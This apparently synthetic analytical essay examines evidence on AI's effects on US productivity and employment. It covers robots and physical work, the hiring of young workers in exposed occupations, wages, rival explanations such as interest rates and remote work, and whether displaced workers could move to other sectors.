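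The link between AI and productivity growth is weaker in comparisons across many industries than in Basmajian's three. Vistage, a business coaching company, describes a St. Louis Fed analysis that compared industries by how much time workers reported saving with AI. For each additional percentage point of time saved, productivity growth was 2.7 points higher relative to its pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in productivity growth between industries. The 2.7-point difference is also more than one point of saved time could produce directly. Either firms are gaining in ways their workers don't notice, or the industries that adopted AI were already improving for other reasons.

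Evidence from other countries is mixed. Wilkins reports that the *Financial Times* described AI use accompanied by faster productivity growth and falling employment as a pattern seen in the US, which might be due more to the American economy's troubles after the pandemic than to AI. But in *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues found that industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, and that this relationship was about as strong in Europe as in the US. They found no clear link between AI use and employment in either place. Europe's smaller gains could therefore come from its lower use of AI, though the study doesn't establish that AI caused the faster growth in Europe or the US.

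## Work that requires a physical presence

More than half of American jobs need someone in a particular place, such as a hospital ward, a building site or the cab of a truck. An AI that could do any task on a computer would take over only part of this work until it could also control capable machines. Whether AGI would disrupt care, construction, farming, transport and repair at the same time as other sectors therefore depends on how quickly robots improve and companies can build them.

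### How much work people can do at a computer

The best-known estimate, made by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman during the pandemic in 2020, is that people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely from home and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* explains that Dingel and Neiman used survey answers to rule out home working for some of the nearly 1,000 occupations in O\*NET. They excluded an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day, or if the average worker used email less than once a month. They counted all the others as possible from home, so 37 percent is an upper limit.

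Whether a job can be done from home is only a proxy for whether it can be done on a computer. Epoch AI used GPT-4o to label each task in O\*NET by whether a person could do it remotely, and 34 percent of tasks qualified. But all five of the most important tasks could be done remotely in only 13 percent of occupations. Part of the gap between that figure and the 2020 estimate of 37 percent probably reflects the looser standards of that year, when many doctors saw patients by video. Epoch AI also checked only a small sample of GPT-4o's labels by hand.

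Bouquet (2026) estimates that tasks exposed to software built on language models account for about 42 percent of employment and 52 percent of the wage bill. By that estimate, roughly half of US wages go to work that AI can't do through a screen.

Much of the work that requires a physical presence isn't manual labour in the usual sense. Nurses and teachers, for example, have to be present but count as professionals. Korinek and colleagues put only 37.6 percent of workers outside white-collar jobs, far fewer than the 63 percent whose jobs Dingel and Neiman judged impossible to do from home.

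### Why reasoning came before dexterity

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to people because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. The effort a task seems to take is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

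A lack of training data also holds back robots. Language models learned from the large amount of text that people had already written, but robots need records that combine images, touch and position in space. These are scarce, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Companies also struggle to share such records because their robots use different hardware and software. Some makers have built centres where robots practise tasks to produce data, and others train robots in simulation. Simulation is fast and avoids damaging equipment, but it may not exactly reproduce physical details such as how a cable bends.

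Hardware is expensive too. MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese humanoid robot at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that a factory would break even at 160,000 yuan, or two years' pay for a worker who costs 80,000 a year. But the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. At that rate, a robot working the same hours as a person would save 40,000 yuan a year, and the break-even price would fall to 80,000. If the robot worked two shifts a day, the break-even price would return to 160,000.

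These robots make more financial sense where wages are high. A robot half as productive as a worker who costs $40,000 a year would save $20,000 a year. At a price of $40,000, close to what the cheaper models cost now, it could pay for itself in two years. So in rich countries, their lack of skill is probably a bigger obstacle than their price.

Mistakes are also more serious in the physical world. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again. A robot that makes 1,000 movements a shift and gets 99 percent of them right makes ten mistakes. On a sorting line, that might mean ten phones in the wrong tray, but a care home could not accept even one dropped resident.

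Machines can replace physical work too, as the decline of farm jobs shows. Combine harvesters succeeded because one part of a wheat field is much like another, and factories create similar regularity by bringing identical parts to the same spot. Much of the manual work people still do is in less predictable places, such as a cramped cellar with a forty-year-old boiler.

### Robots and driverless cars in 2026

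Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, and now use about 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 59 percent of the new robots. Installations rose by 12 percent in the United States but fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth of about 7 percent a year from 2026. MERICS notes that most robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines built for a single purpose, so better AI would not let them do a plumber's job.

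Outside factories, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24 percent, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints another federation announcement. Nearly half move goods. The next largest group is hospitality robots, which mostly guide or inform visitors, followed by cleaning robots, which mostly clean floors. These machines take over small parts of jobs in hotels and hospitals.

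Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI doing a whole manual task for paying customers in public. Waymo had opened its service in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride.

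Competition from self-driving taxis may already be affecting human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. The timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo caused the decline.

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even at that pace, it has to expand city by city. A driver in Los Angeles could lose most of their work years before a driver in a small town notices any change, so the disruption may not happen all at once even within one occupation.

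### What humanoid robots do for a living

Humanoid robots matter to this dispute because they could in principle use the stairs, doors and tools that people use. One design could then be used in many trades, as one language model is already used in many offices. So far, though, companies have demonstrated humanoids far more often than they have put them to work. MERICS warns that robots in promotional videos seldom act autonomously, and that they usually follow pre-programmed movements or are controlled remotely by a person. The International Federation of Robotics says that most current uses are specialised and often need a remote operator.

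Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted just over 22,000 worldwide in the first half of the year. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, as 廖 (2026) reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. For all of 2025, the federation counted only about 7,000, but it excluded robots 140 centimetres or shorter and those meant for research or entertainment.

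Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 19 percent went to guiding and serving customers, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore accounted for about 4,000 robots, some of them in trials. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in places such as parks and shops, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's later figures.

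The accounts of Agility Robotics, an American robot maker, also show how little paid work there is. The company earned $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor site's summary of Agility's stock market filing. Its main customer was using three of its robots. Agility also has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots to be shipped in 2027, but the buyer is a related party, so the order is weak evidence of wider demand.

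### How long robots would take to match a tenth of manual workers

Even a very skilled robot would need time to spread, because factories have to build every copy. The 37.6 percent of American workers outside white-collar jobs come to about 60 million people, if roughly 160 million are in work, and a tenth of that is 6 million. Counterpoint expects companies to ship about 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026. If annual output then grows at a rate g, the total after n years, counting 2026 as the first, is

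50,000 × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g

Morgan Stanley forecasts that humanoid robot shipments in China will reach 446,000 a year by 2030, as the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reported. Going from 50,000 to 446,000 in four years would require growth of about 73 percent a year. The table compares this rate with a slower one and a faster one.

| Growth in annual output | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 6 million |
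|---|---|---|
| 7% | The federation's forecast for industrial robots | 33 |
| 73% | Morgan Stanley's forecast for humanoids | 8 |
| 210% | Counterpoint's estimate of humanoid growth in 2026 | 5 |

At 73 percent, the total would pass 6 million early in 2034. That estimate is generous because it assumes that every robot goes to the United States, none wears out and each does the work of one person. If each did half a person's work, the date would be just over a year later. If only 18 percent of the robots went to factories and warehouses, as in the first half of 2026, it would be about three years later.

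The growth rate matters far more than these corrections, and a rate of 73 percent may be hard to sustain. Companies would have to build about 2.3 million humanoids in 2033 alone, nearly four times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. They would need new plants and far more motors, sensors and precision screws.

Six million robots would not necessarily leave building sites without workers, either. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), yet its manufacturers still employ many people.

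### A lasting refuge or a short delay

People who expect manual jobs to outlast automation can point to the slow spread of robots and the variety of places where people work. An electrician may visit five houses in a week, each with different wiring. A company can redesign a warehouse to suit its robots, but a robot doing home repairs would have to work in each house as it is. On this reasoning, driving and warehouse work would change well before home repairs and personal care. Displaced office workers might move into the trades that robots reach last, though that would put downward pressure on pay.

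Hands-on work might also pay better if AI made computer work cheap, because it would then be among the scarce tasks in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link economy. Epoch AI doubts that it would be so scarce, because it thinks remote tasks can often replace in-person ones. Its evidence is that US output fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the spring of 2020, although roughly a third of workers had moved to remote work and millions of others had stopped working. Epoch AI estimates that automating all remote work would double the size of the economy even on pessimistic assumptions, and would probably make it ten times as large.

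The pandemic is weak evidence that software could make up for a lack of physical labor, because it mostly changed where people did their existing tasks. Nurses, farm workers and delivery drivers kept going to work, and the people at home depended on them. An economy ten times as large would need many more buildings and repairs, and a few months of remote work can't show whether software could compensate for a shortage of builders.

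Amodei accepts the argument that the delay would be short because AI would help design and control the robots. Once one robot has learned a task, a company can also copy its software to thousands of others of the same model. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that, according to AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, its first workstation on a factory line took about four months to set up and later ones took one to two weeks. This is the company's own claim about copies of the same workstation, so it is weak evidence of how long a robot would take to learn a new trade.

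AI would probably shorten some delays much more than others. It could write better control software and test thousands of designs in simulation within weeks. But companies would still have to build factories, and a care robot would still need months of supervised use before anyone could trust it with frail people. It seems plausible that AI could cut the delay from thirty years to ten, but not to one or two, at least for large numbers of robots.

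AI could also change manual work without robots, by guiding people through it. A beginner could point a phone camera at a faulty boiler while AI identified the problem and explained which valve to close. The beginner would still need steady hands, and the law might still require a licensed gas fitter. But if repairers are scarce mainly because too few people can diagnose faults, many more people could do the work, and experienced repairers could earn less. This could happen within a few years of AI becoming good at diagnosis, even if robots improved slowly.

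Manual jobs also include office tasks. Care workers keep records, and repairers write quotes and order parts. AI did so well in the MIT study on this office part of repair work. Suppose a home-care worker spends 32 hours a week with clients and 8 on records and scheduling. If AI took over the records and scheduling, the worker could spend 25 percent more time with clients, or the agency could cover the same visits with a fifth fewer staff.

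Office tasks in care, construction and transport need no robot, so AI could take them over at about the same time as it does in banks and law firms. A building company might then cut its estimators and billing clerks many years before its bricklayers.

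## What employment data show so far

If AI is already replacing people, junior office workers should be among the first affected. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, none of the main American studies of employment records has found widespread job losses. Several have found that employers hire fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, while others have found no clear effect on young people.

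### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

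People aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there would have been 110 in 2026 if those occupations had kept pace, but there were only 89. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent. In July 2025 it was 15 percent.

The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed groups at firms that ADP had served since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree.

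| Age | Difference in growth, in percentage points | After adjusting for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the youngest group's figures differ from zero by more than chance would easily explain, and the adjusted one only just does. Older workers are a useful comparison because if customers had simply wanted less accounting, firms would have needed fewer 45-year-old accountants too.

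The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. A firm that hires less can shrink its junior staff quite quickly without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 100 juniors, a fifth of them leave or move up each year, and it normally hires 20 replacements. If it hires only 15 a year, it will have 88 juniors after three years.

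Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks by itself from those where it mostly helps. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, which is roughly the distance from an average occupation to the edge of the top sixth. It was 4 points lower among people in their late twenties and less than 1 point lower among the over-50s. Where AI mostly helped, employment was flat or rising, and workers in their forties did slightly better than they otherwise would have.

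This may be because AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained on the job, and young people have mostly the first kind. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but that pattern became statistically insignificant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education. Experienced workers' gains in occupations that depend on practice were more robust to that adjustment.

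The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. ADP's clients also overrepresent large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment at those clients grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. In the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The discrepancy between the two sources came mainly from education, health care and public administration, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the study, and revisions to the national survey explain part of it. So the 19 percent figure describes ADP's clients well but may considerably overstate the national gap.

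### Longer searches for work

Unemployment data also suggest that hiring has slowed in occupations more exposed to AI. Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) that unemployment had risen more in these occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in them were not losing or leaving their jobs any faster, but they took longer to find new ones.

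Unemployment can rise this way even if layoffs stay the same. If a share s of workers lose or leave their jobs each month, and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at about

s / (s + f)

With a job separation rate of 1.5 percent and a job-finding rate of 30 percent, the steady-state unemployment rate is 4.8 percent. If the job-finding rate falls to 25 percent, the unemployment rate rises to 5.7 percent. Layoff counts would not show this change.

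Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond have tried to estimate how much of the recent difficulty in finding work comes from AI. They separate people who are almost always employed, about 55 percent of the population, from a smaller group who want to work but are unemployed more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of unemployed people who found a job fell by 13 percentage points in the first group and only 2 points in the second, according to one Richmond Fed article. The two rates usually fall together in a recession.

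In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) then split both groups by their occupations' exposure to AI. The chances of leaving unemployment fell the most for the steadily employed people in exposed occupations. But they are a small share of the unemployed, so they account for at most a third of the overall decline since mid-2023. People in less exposed occupations account for about half.

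Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the unusual part of the decline to AI, but their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. They use exposure scores from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. They also note that a similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s, which they link to the spread of personal computers. The dot-com boom collapsed around the same time, so a slump in technology hiring might produce the same pattern on its own.

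Earlier in the year, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed had reached a similar view of the overall effect in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They found that employment had fallen more in occupations highly exposed to AI, but only among younger workers, which suggested that AI had raised national unemployment only slightly.

### Job postings and AI agents

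Most of these studies cover years when people mainly used AI as a chatbot. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) looks at AI agents. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. The paper counts the text of a response as agent use if the model ended the response by calling a software tool, for example to run code or search a database. Agents' share of the text that OpenRouter processed rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

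Borri and colleagues estimated each company's exposure to agents from its share price because they did not observe which companies used them. A company scored high if its shares tended to do better than expected, given the overall market, in weeks when agent use grew quickly. They then compared 1,784 listed companies, which had published a total of 34.8 million job postings since 2022.

A company one standard deviation more exposed than another in the same industry had 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower growth over nine. Borri and colleagues also compared postings before and after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its programming agent, Claude Code, in September 2025. Before the release, postings grew at similar rates at more and less exposed companies. In the six months afterwards, growth was 4.7 percent lower for each standard deviation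 of exposure. Postings for non-senior jobs fell behind by about 4.5 percent, but the estimate for senior jobs was not statistically significant.

Companies with high scores were somewhat more likely to mention AI agents in later financial reports, so the scores seem to contain some information about agents. But they are an odd measure of which companies use agents. Consumer durables, which includes cars and furniture, had the highest average score of any industry, and share prices also respond to interest rates, tariffs and investors' moods.

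The timing also raises doubt about whether agents were replacing junior staff, because the effect should then probably have grown as companies used more of them. Postings at more exposed companies had already fallen behind in October 2025, the first month after the release, when agents' share of OpenRouter's traffic had risen to only 10.3 percent. That share reached 63.8 percent by June 2026, but the estimated effect was slightly smaller over nine months than over six. Managers may have stopped hiring because they expected agents to improve, but something else may also have set these companies apart that autumn.

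Job postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI makes job advertisements easier to write, which could lead employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling. If so, the true decline in hiring could be larger than the decline Borri and colleagues found.

### What graduates' records show

New graduates are a good group to study because they all need to find jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors by how exposed they are to AI. For graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

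Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such decline. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August, when new graduates start looking for work. Fairlie and Wu expected any effect of AI to be clearest in summer 2026, because many employers were using it by then.

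Graduates' unemployment did not spike that summer compared with the previous four, nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment figures leave out anyone who has not looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but said they were not searching. Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure showed no significant increase that summer either.

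In an analysis dated 14 October 2026, the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, also found no link between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow AI's arrival in workplaces.

Evidence from Denmark supports the same conclusion. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' chatbot use to government records of their jobs and pay, and in 2025 they reported that chatbot use had no significant effect on earnings or hours. Government records are more reliable than survey answers, but these records predate the agents that Borri and colleagues studied.

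In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched unemployment insurance claims to claimants' occupations. By May 2026, claims from occupations exposed to AI had not surged statewide, but they had risen and stayed high among college-educated workers, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in the information and professional services industries. The latest update does not suggest a steady rise, since the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4 percent in September 2026, to about 49,900.

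### How these findings can all be true

Some of the disagreement disappears once the size of the affected group is clear. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the employees in the ADP study, and in 2022 about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The gap between an 11 percent fall and a 10 percent rise is 21 points, so the missing jobs come to at most

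0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. An effect that small could easily disappear among the other changes in national employment, even if AI caused all of it.

The gap also exaggerates how many young people are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in offices and 100 in restaurants, and five move from offices to restaurants. Office employment is now 95 and restaurant employment is 105, so office employment is about 10 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with restaurants, even though nobody has become unemployed. Something like this may have happened at ADP's clients, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent.

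The studies of graduates measure different outcomes, which helps to reconcile their findings. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's study, but in the Census Bureau's study the same graduate has lower earnings and works in a lower-paying sector. Unemployment rates are therefore a poor way to detect AI's effect on people who can't afford to wait for the job they trained for.

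Fairlie and Wu's comparison would also miss damage that built up before 2026, because they compared 2026 with the summers of 2022 to 2025, and the gap in the ADP data had already reached 15 percent by July 2025. A further widening to 19 percent would be much harder to detect than the whole change since 2022.

Surveys may also be too small to detect moderate effects. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 7 percent of them are unemployed. The rate would have to rise by about 2.2 percentage points between summers before economists could confidently rule out chance. If employment fell by 5 points among the most exposed fifth of graduates and stayed the same among the rest, the average would fall by only one point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to repeat their analysis with the Current Population Survey, because it contains few people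 of any given age and occupation.

Unemployment insurance claims miss graduates whom nobody has hired, because people can usually claim only if they have worked and lost a job. The lack of a statewide surge in claims in California is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs but weak evidence about hiring. The increase in claims among college-educated workers is harder to reconcile with the ADP data, in which young people in exposed occupations left their jobs less often. California's technology companies may have cut staff while similar employers elsewhere only stopped recruiting.

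An industry can also grow while hiring fewer junior workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) contrasts two studies. Johnston and Makridis found that sectors more exposed to AI gained employment up to 2024. Tucker found that employers in exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT's release, though some of that decline may have begun earlier. Both findings could be right if, for example, a growing consulting firm adds experienced staff but hires fewer graduates.

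These explanations can't account for the whole difference, because the American Community Survey should have shown more than a sixth of the ADP gap if that gap applied to the whole country. Most plausibly, employers nationally have reduced entry-level hiring in exposed occupations, but by less than ADP's clients have.

### What has happened to pay

Most of these studies found little sign of lower pay, although employers who need fewer workers might be expected to pay them less. In the ADP data, base pay changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations. Borri and colleagues found no fall in the wages that exposed companies advertised. Employers may be reluctant to cut pay, or AI may have made some jobs easier and others more skilled, with offsetting effects on pay. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of income in many exposed professions.

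Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* and found almost the opposite. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in occupations where people used Claude heavily, but employment was unaffected. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

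The breakdown by income makes it hard to accept that AI caused the decline. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers and 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while top earners had no significant loss. Yet AI has affected programmers and analysts far more than most service workers. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises during the labor shortage after the pandemic, so their wage growth was likely to slow anyway.

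The 13 percent fall in earnings for graduates with exposed majors is consistent with the ADP figures. Graduates' earnings can fall without any employer cutting the pay for a job. If a bank hires fewer new analysts at the same pay, for example, the graduates it turns away earn less elsewhere.

### Whether the effect has spread beyond technology

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether AI had affected only software companies, which would make their findings weak evidence about other sectors. They removed computer occupations and then technology firms from their data. The gap between more and less exposed young workers barely changed without the computer occupations and shrank only slightly without the technology firms. The gap also appeared in occupations that people can't easily do from home. The more exposed workers in that group include bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists.

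Workers without degrees may also be affected at slightly older ages. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment in jobs more exposed to AI diverged from employment in less exposed jobs for people up to age 30, so experience may protect a bookkeeping clerk less than it protects a lawyer.

Borri and colleagues found lower growth in job postings at exposed companies in all five of the broad industry groups they compared, which, taken at face value, means that the effect of agents has spread well beyond technology. The largest effect was in health care, where growth was 7.5 percent lower for each standard deviation of exposure, but the case that AI has reduced hiring there is still weak. On average, health companies' share prices fell in weeks when agent use grew, so an "exposed" health company may be one whose shares fell less. Listed companies are also a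 poor sample of health care, much of which Americans get from non-profit hospitals and small practices. Health care is also one of the three sectors where the ADP gap and the national survey differ most.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies job postings, and the policy group RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that white-collar employment was about 1.5 million jobs below its earlier trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). It was about 31.9 million, but would have been about 33.4 million if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers think most of the gap comes from jobs that employers never created, rather than from layoffs.

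White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. More than half of the 1.5 million shortfall is therefore growth that did not happen, and that part of the estimate assumes the old trend would have continued. The shortfall is about 4.5 percent of the expected total. It would disappear if underlying growth over the seven years since 2019 had been about 0.65 percentage points a year lower than the old trend, for example because the population was ageing.

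The estimate also defines white-collar work narrowly, covering about a fifth of American jobs, whereas Korinek and colleagues' definition covers 62.4 percent. The missing jobs equal roughly 1 percent of national employment, far too few to show that most sectors have changed. Job postings are a better sign of AI's influence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

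The investment bank Goldman Sachs has changed its assessment more visibly. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) traces three of its analyses. In August, the bank said AI's drag on hiring was clear but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". In a late October memo, it said the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. In an analysis that Wilkins reported in December, the strategist Sarah Dong described weak job markets in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

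Two months is a short time for AI to move from one industry to several, so some of this change probably reflects what the bank's analysts looked for. Their lists also mix industries with occupations. Insurers, airlines and shops all employ marketing and customer service staff, so if AI replaces some of those people, it affects many industries at once but only a small part of each.

Layoff data don't show that job losses from AI are accelerating. According to Dong, companies blamed AI for about 1,200 job cuts in October 2026, compared with an average of about 5,000 a month since May 2023 (208,000 in total). These counts are unreliable and could be too high or too low, because a manager might blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. They also leave out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

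The clearest divide in this evidence is between junior and senior staff, and it appears in many industries. That partly fits Amodei's expectation that AI will displace people by level of ability more than by profession. It doesn't yet support his forecast of large losses, because experienced workers in the same occupations have mostly kept their jobs. It is also compatible with slow diffusion of AI, since employers can stop recruiting juniors for a few routine tasks long before they reorganise the rest of the work.

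### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and older trends

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so companies invest and hire less, and may cut recruitment before they dismiss staff. But higher rates usually reduce employment most in construction and similar work, and AI can do little of that work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, the gap for young workers stayed at about 18 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

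This is fairly strong evidence against interest rates as the main cause, though it doesn't rule them out. The measure of how occupations respond to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods. The 2022 rate increases may have hurt technology start-ups and their suppliers more than past experience suggests. A tax change in the same year also stopped companies from deducting all their software development costs at once. Neither explanation easily accounts for a gap that remains when technology firms are left out.

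The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains more. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because people could do much of that work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the boom. The other 17 came later and took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level.

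Someone who measured from 2020 could therefore blame AI for a decline almost twice as large as the later data support. The 17 points are harder to explain as a correction, because a correction should have stopped once employment returned to normal. But companies may have overshot if they had hired so many people in 2021 and 2022 that they could go years without recruiting more.

Young graduates' position was also weakening long before ChatGPT. Business Journal Daily's *Job Advantage for College Grads Shrinks, Economic Adviser Says* reports Kaymak's finding that recent graduates used to find work faster than people with only a high school education, but that this began to change after 2000. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) found that graduates are still underrepresented among people who have been out of work for more than six months, but that this advantage is also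 shrinking. A trend that began 20 years before language models clearly has causes other than AI, though AI could have added to it. Smith's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026), from the Dallas Fed, also treats AI as one cause among others, and argues that it has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring, because AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Managers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. The two teams used different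 data and defined "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among graduates in 2026 was linked to remote work, so the dispute is far from settled.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the ADP results the most, halving the gap for young workers from about 18 to 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. But if AI is best at the knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent graduates, so there are few jobs with similar shares of graduates to compare. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. At the lower end, AI could still have closed off many first jobs, but the evidence for any effect would be much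 weaker.

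## Whether displaced workers would have other jobs to go to

Young people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation can still build careers in other fields if employers there are hiring. On retraining, Amodei argues that general-purpose AI would close off those other fields in the same few years. The harm would depend on both how many sectors lose jobs and how many jobs each one loses.

### One sector or all ten

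Suppose an economy has ten sectors with 100 workers each. If AI takes over all the work in one sector, 100 people need new jobs. The other nine sectors employ 900 people, so to hire them all they have to grow by

100 / 900 ≈ 11.1%

or about 1.1 percent a year for ten years.

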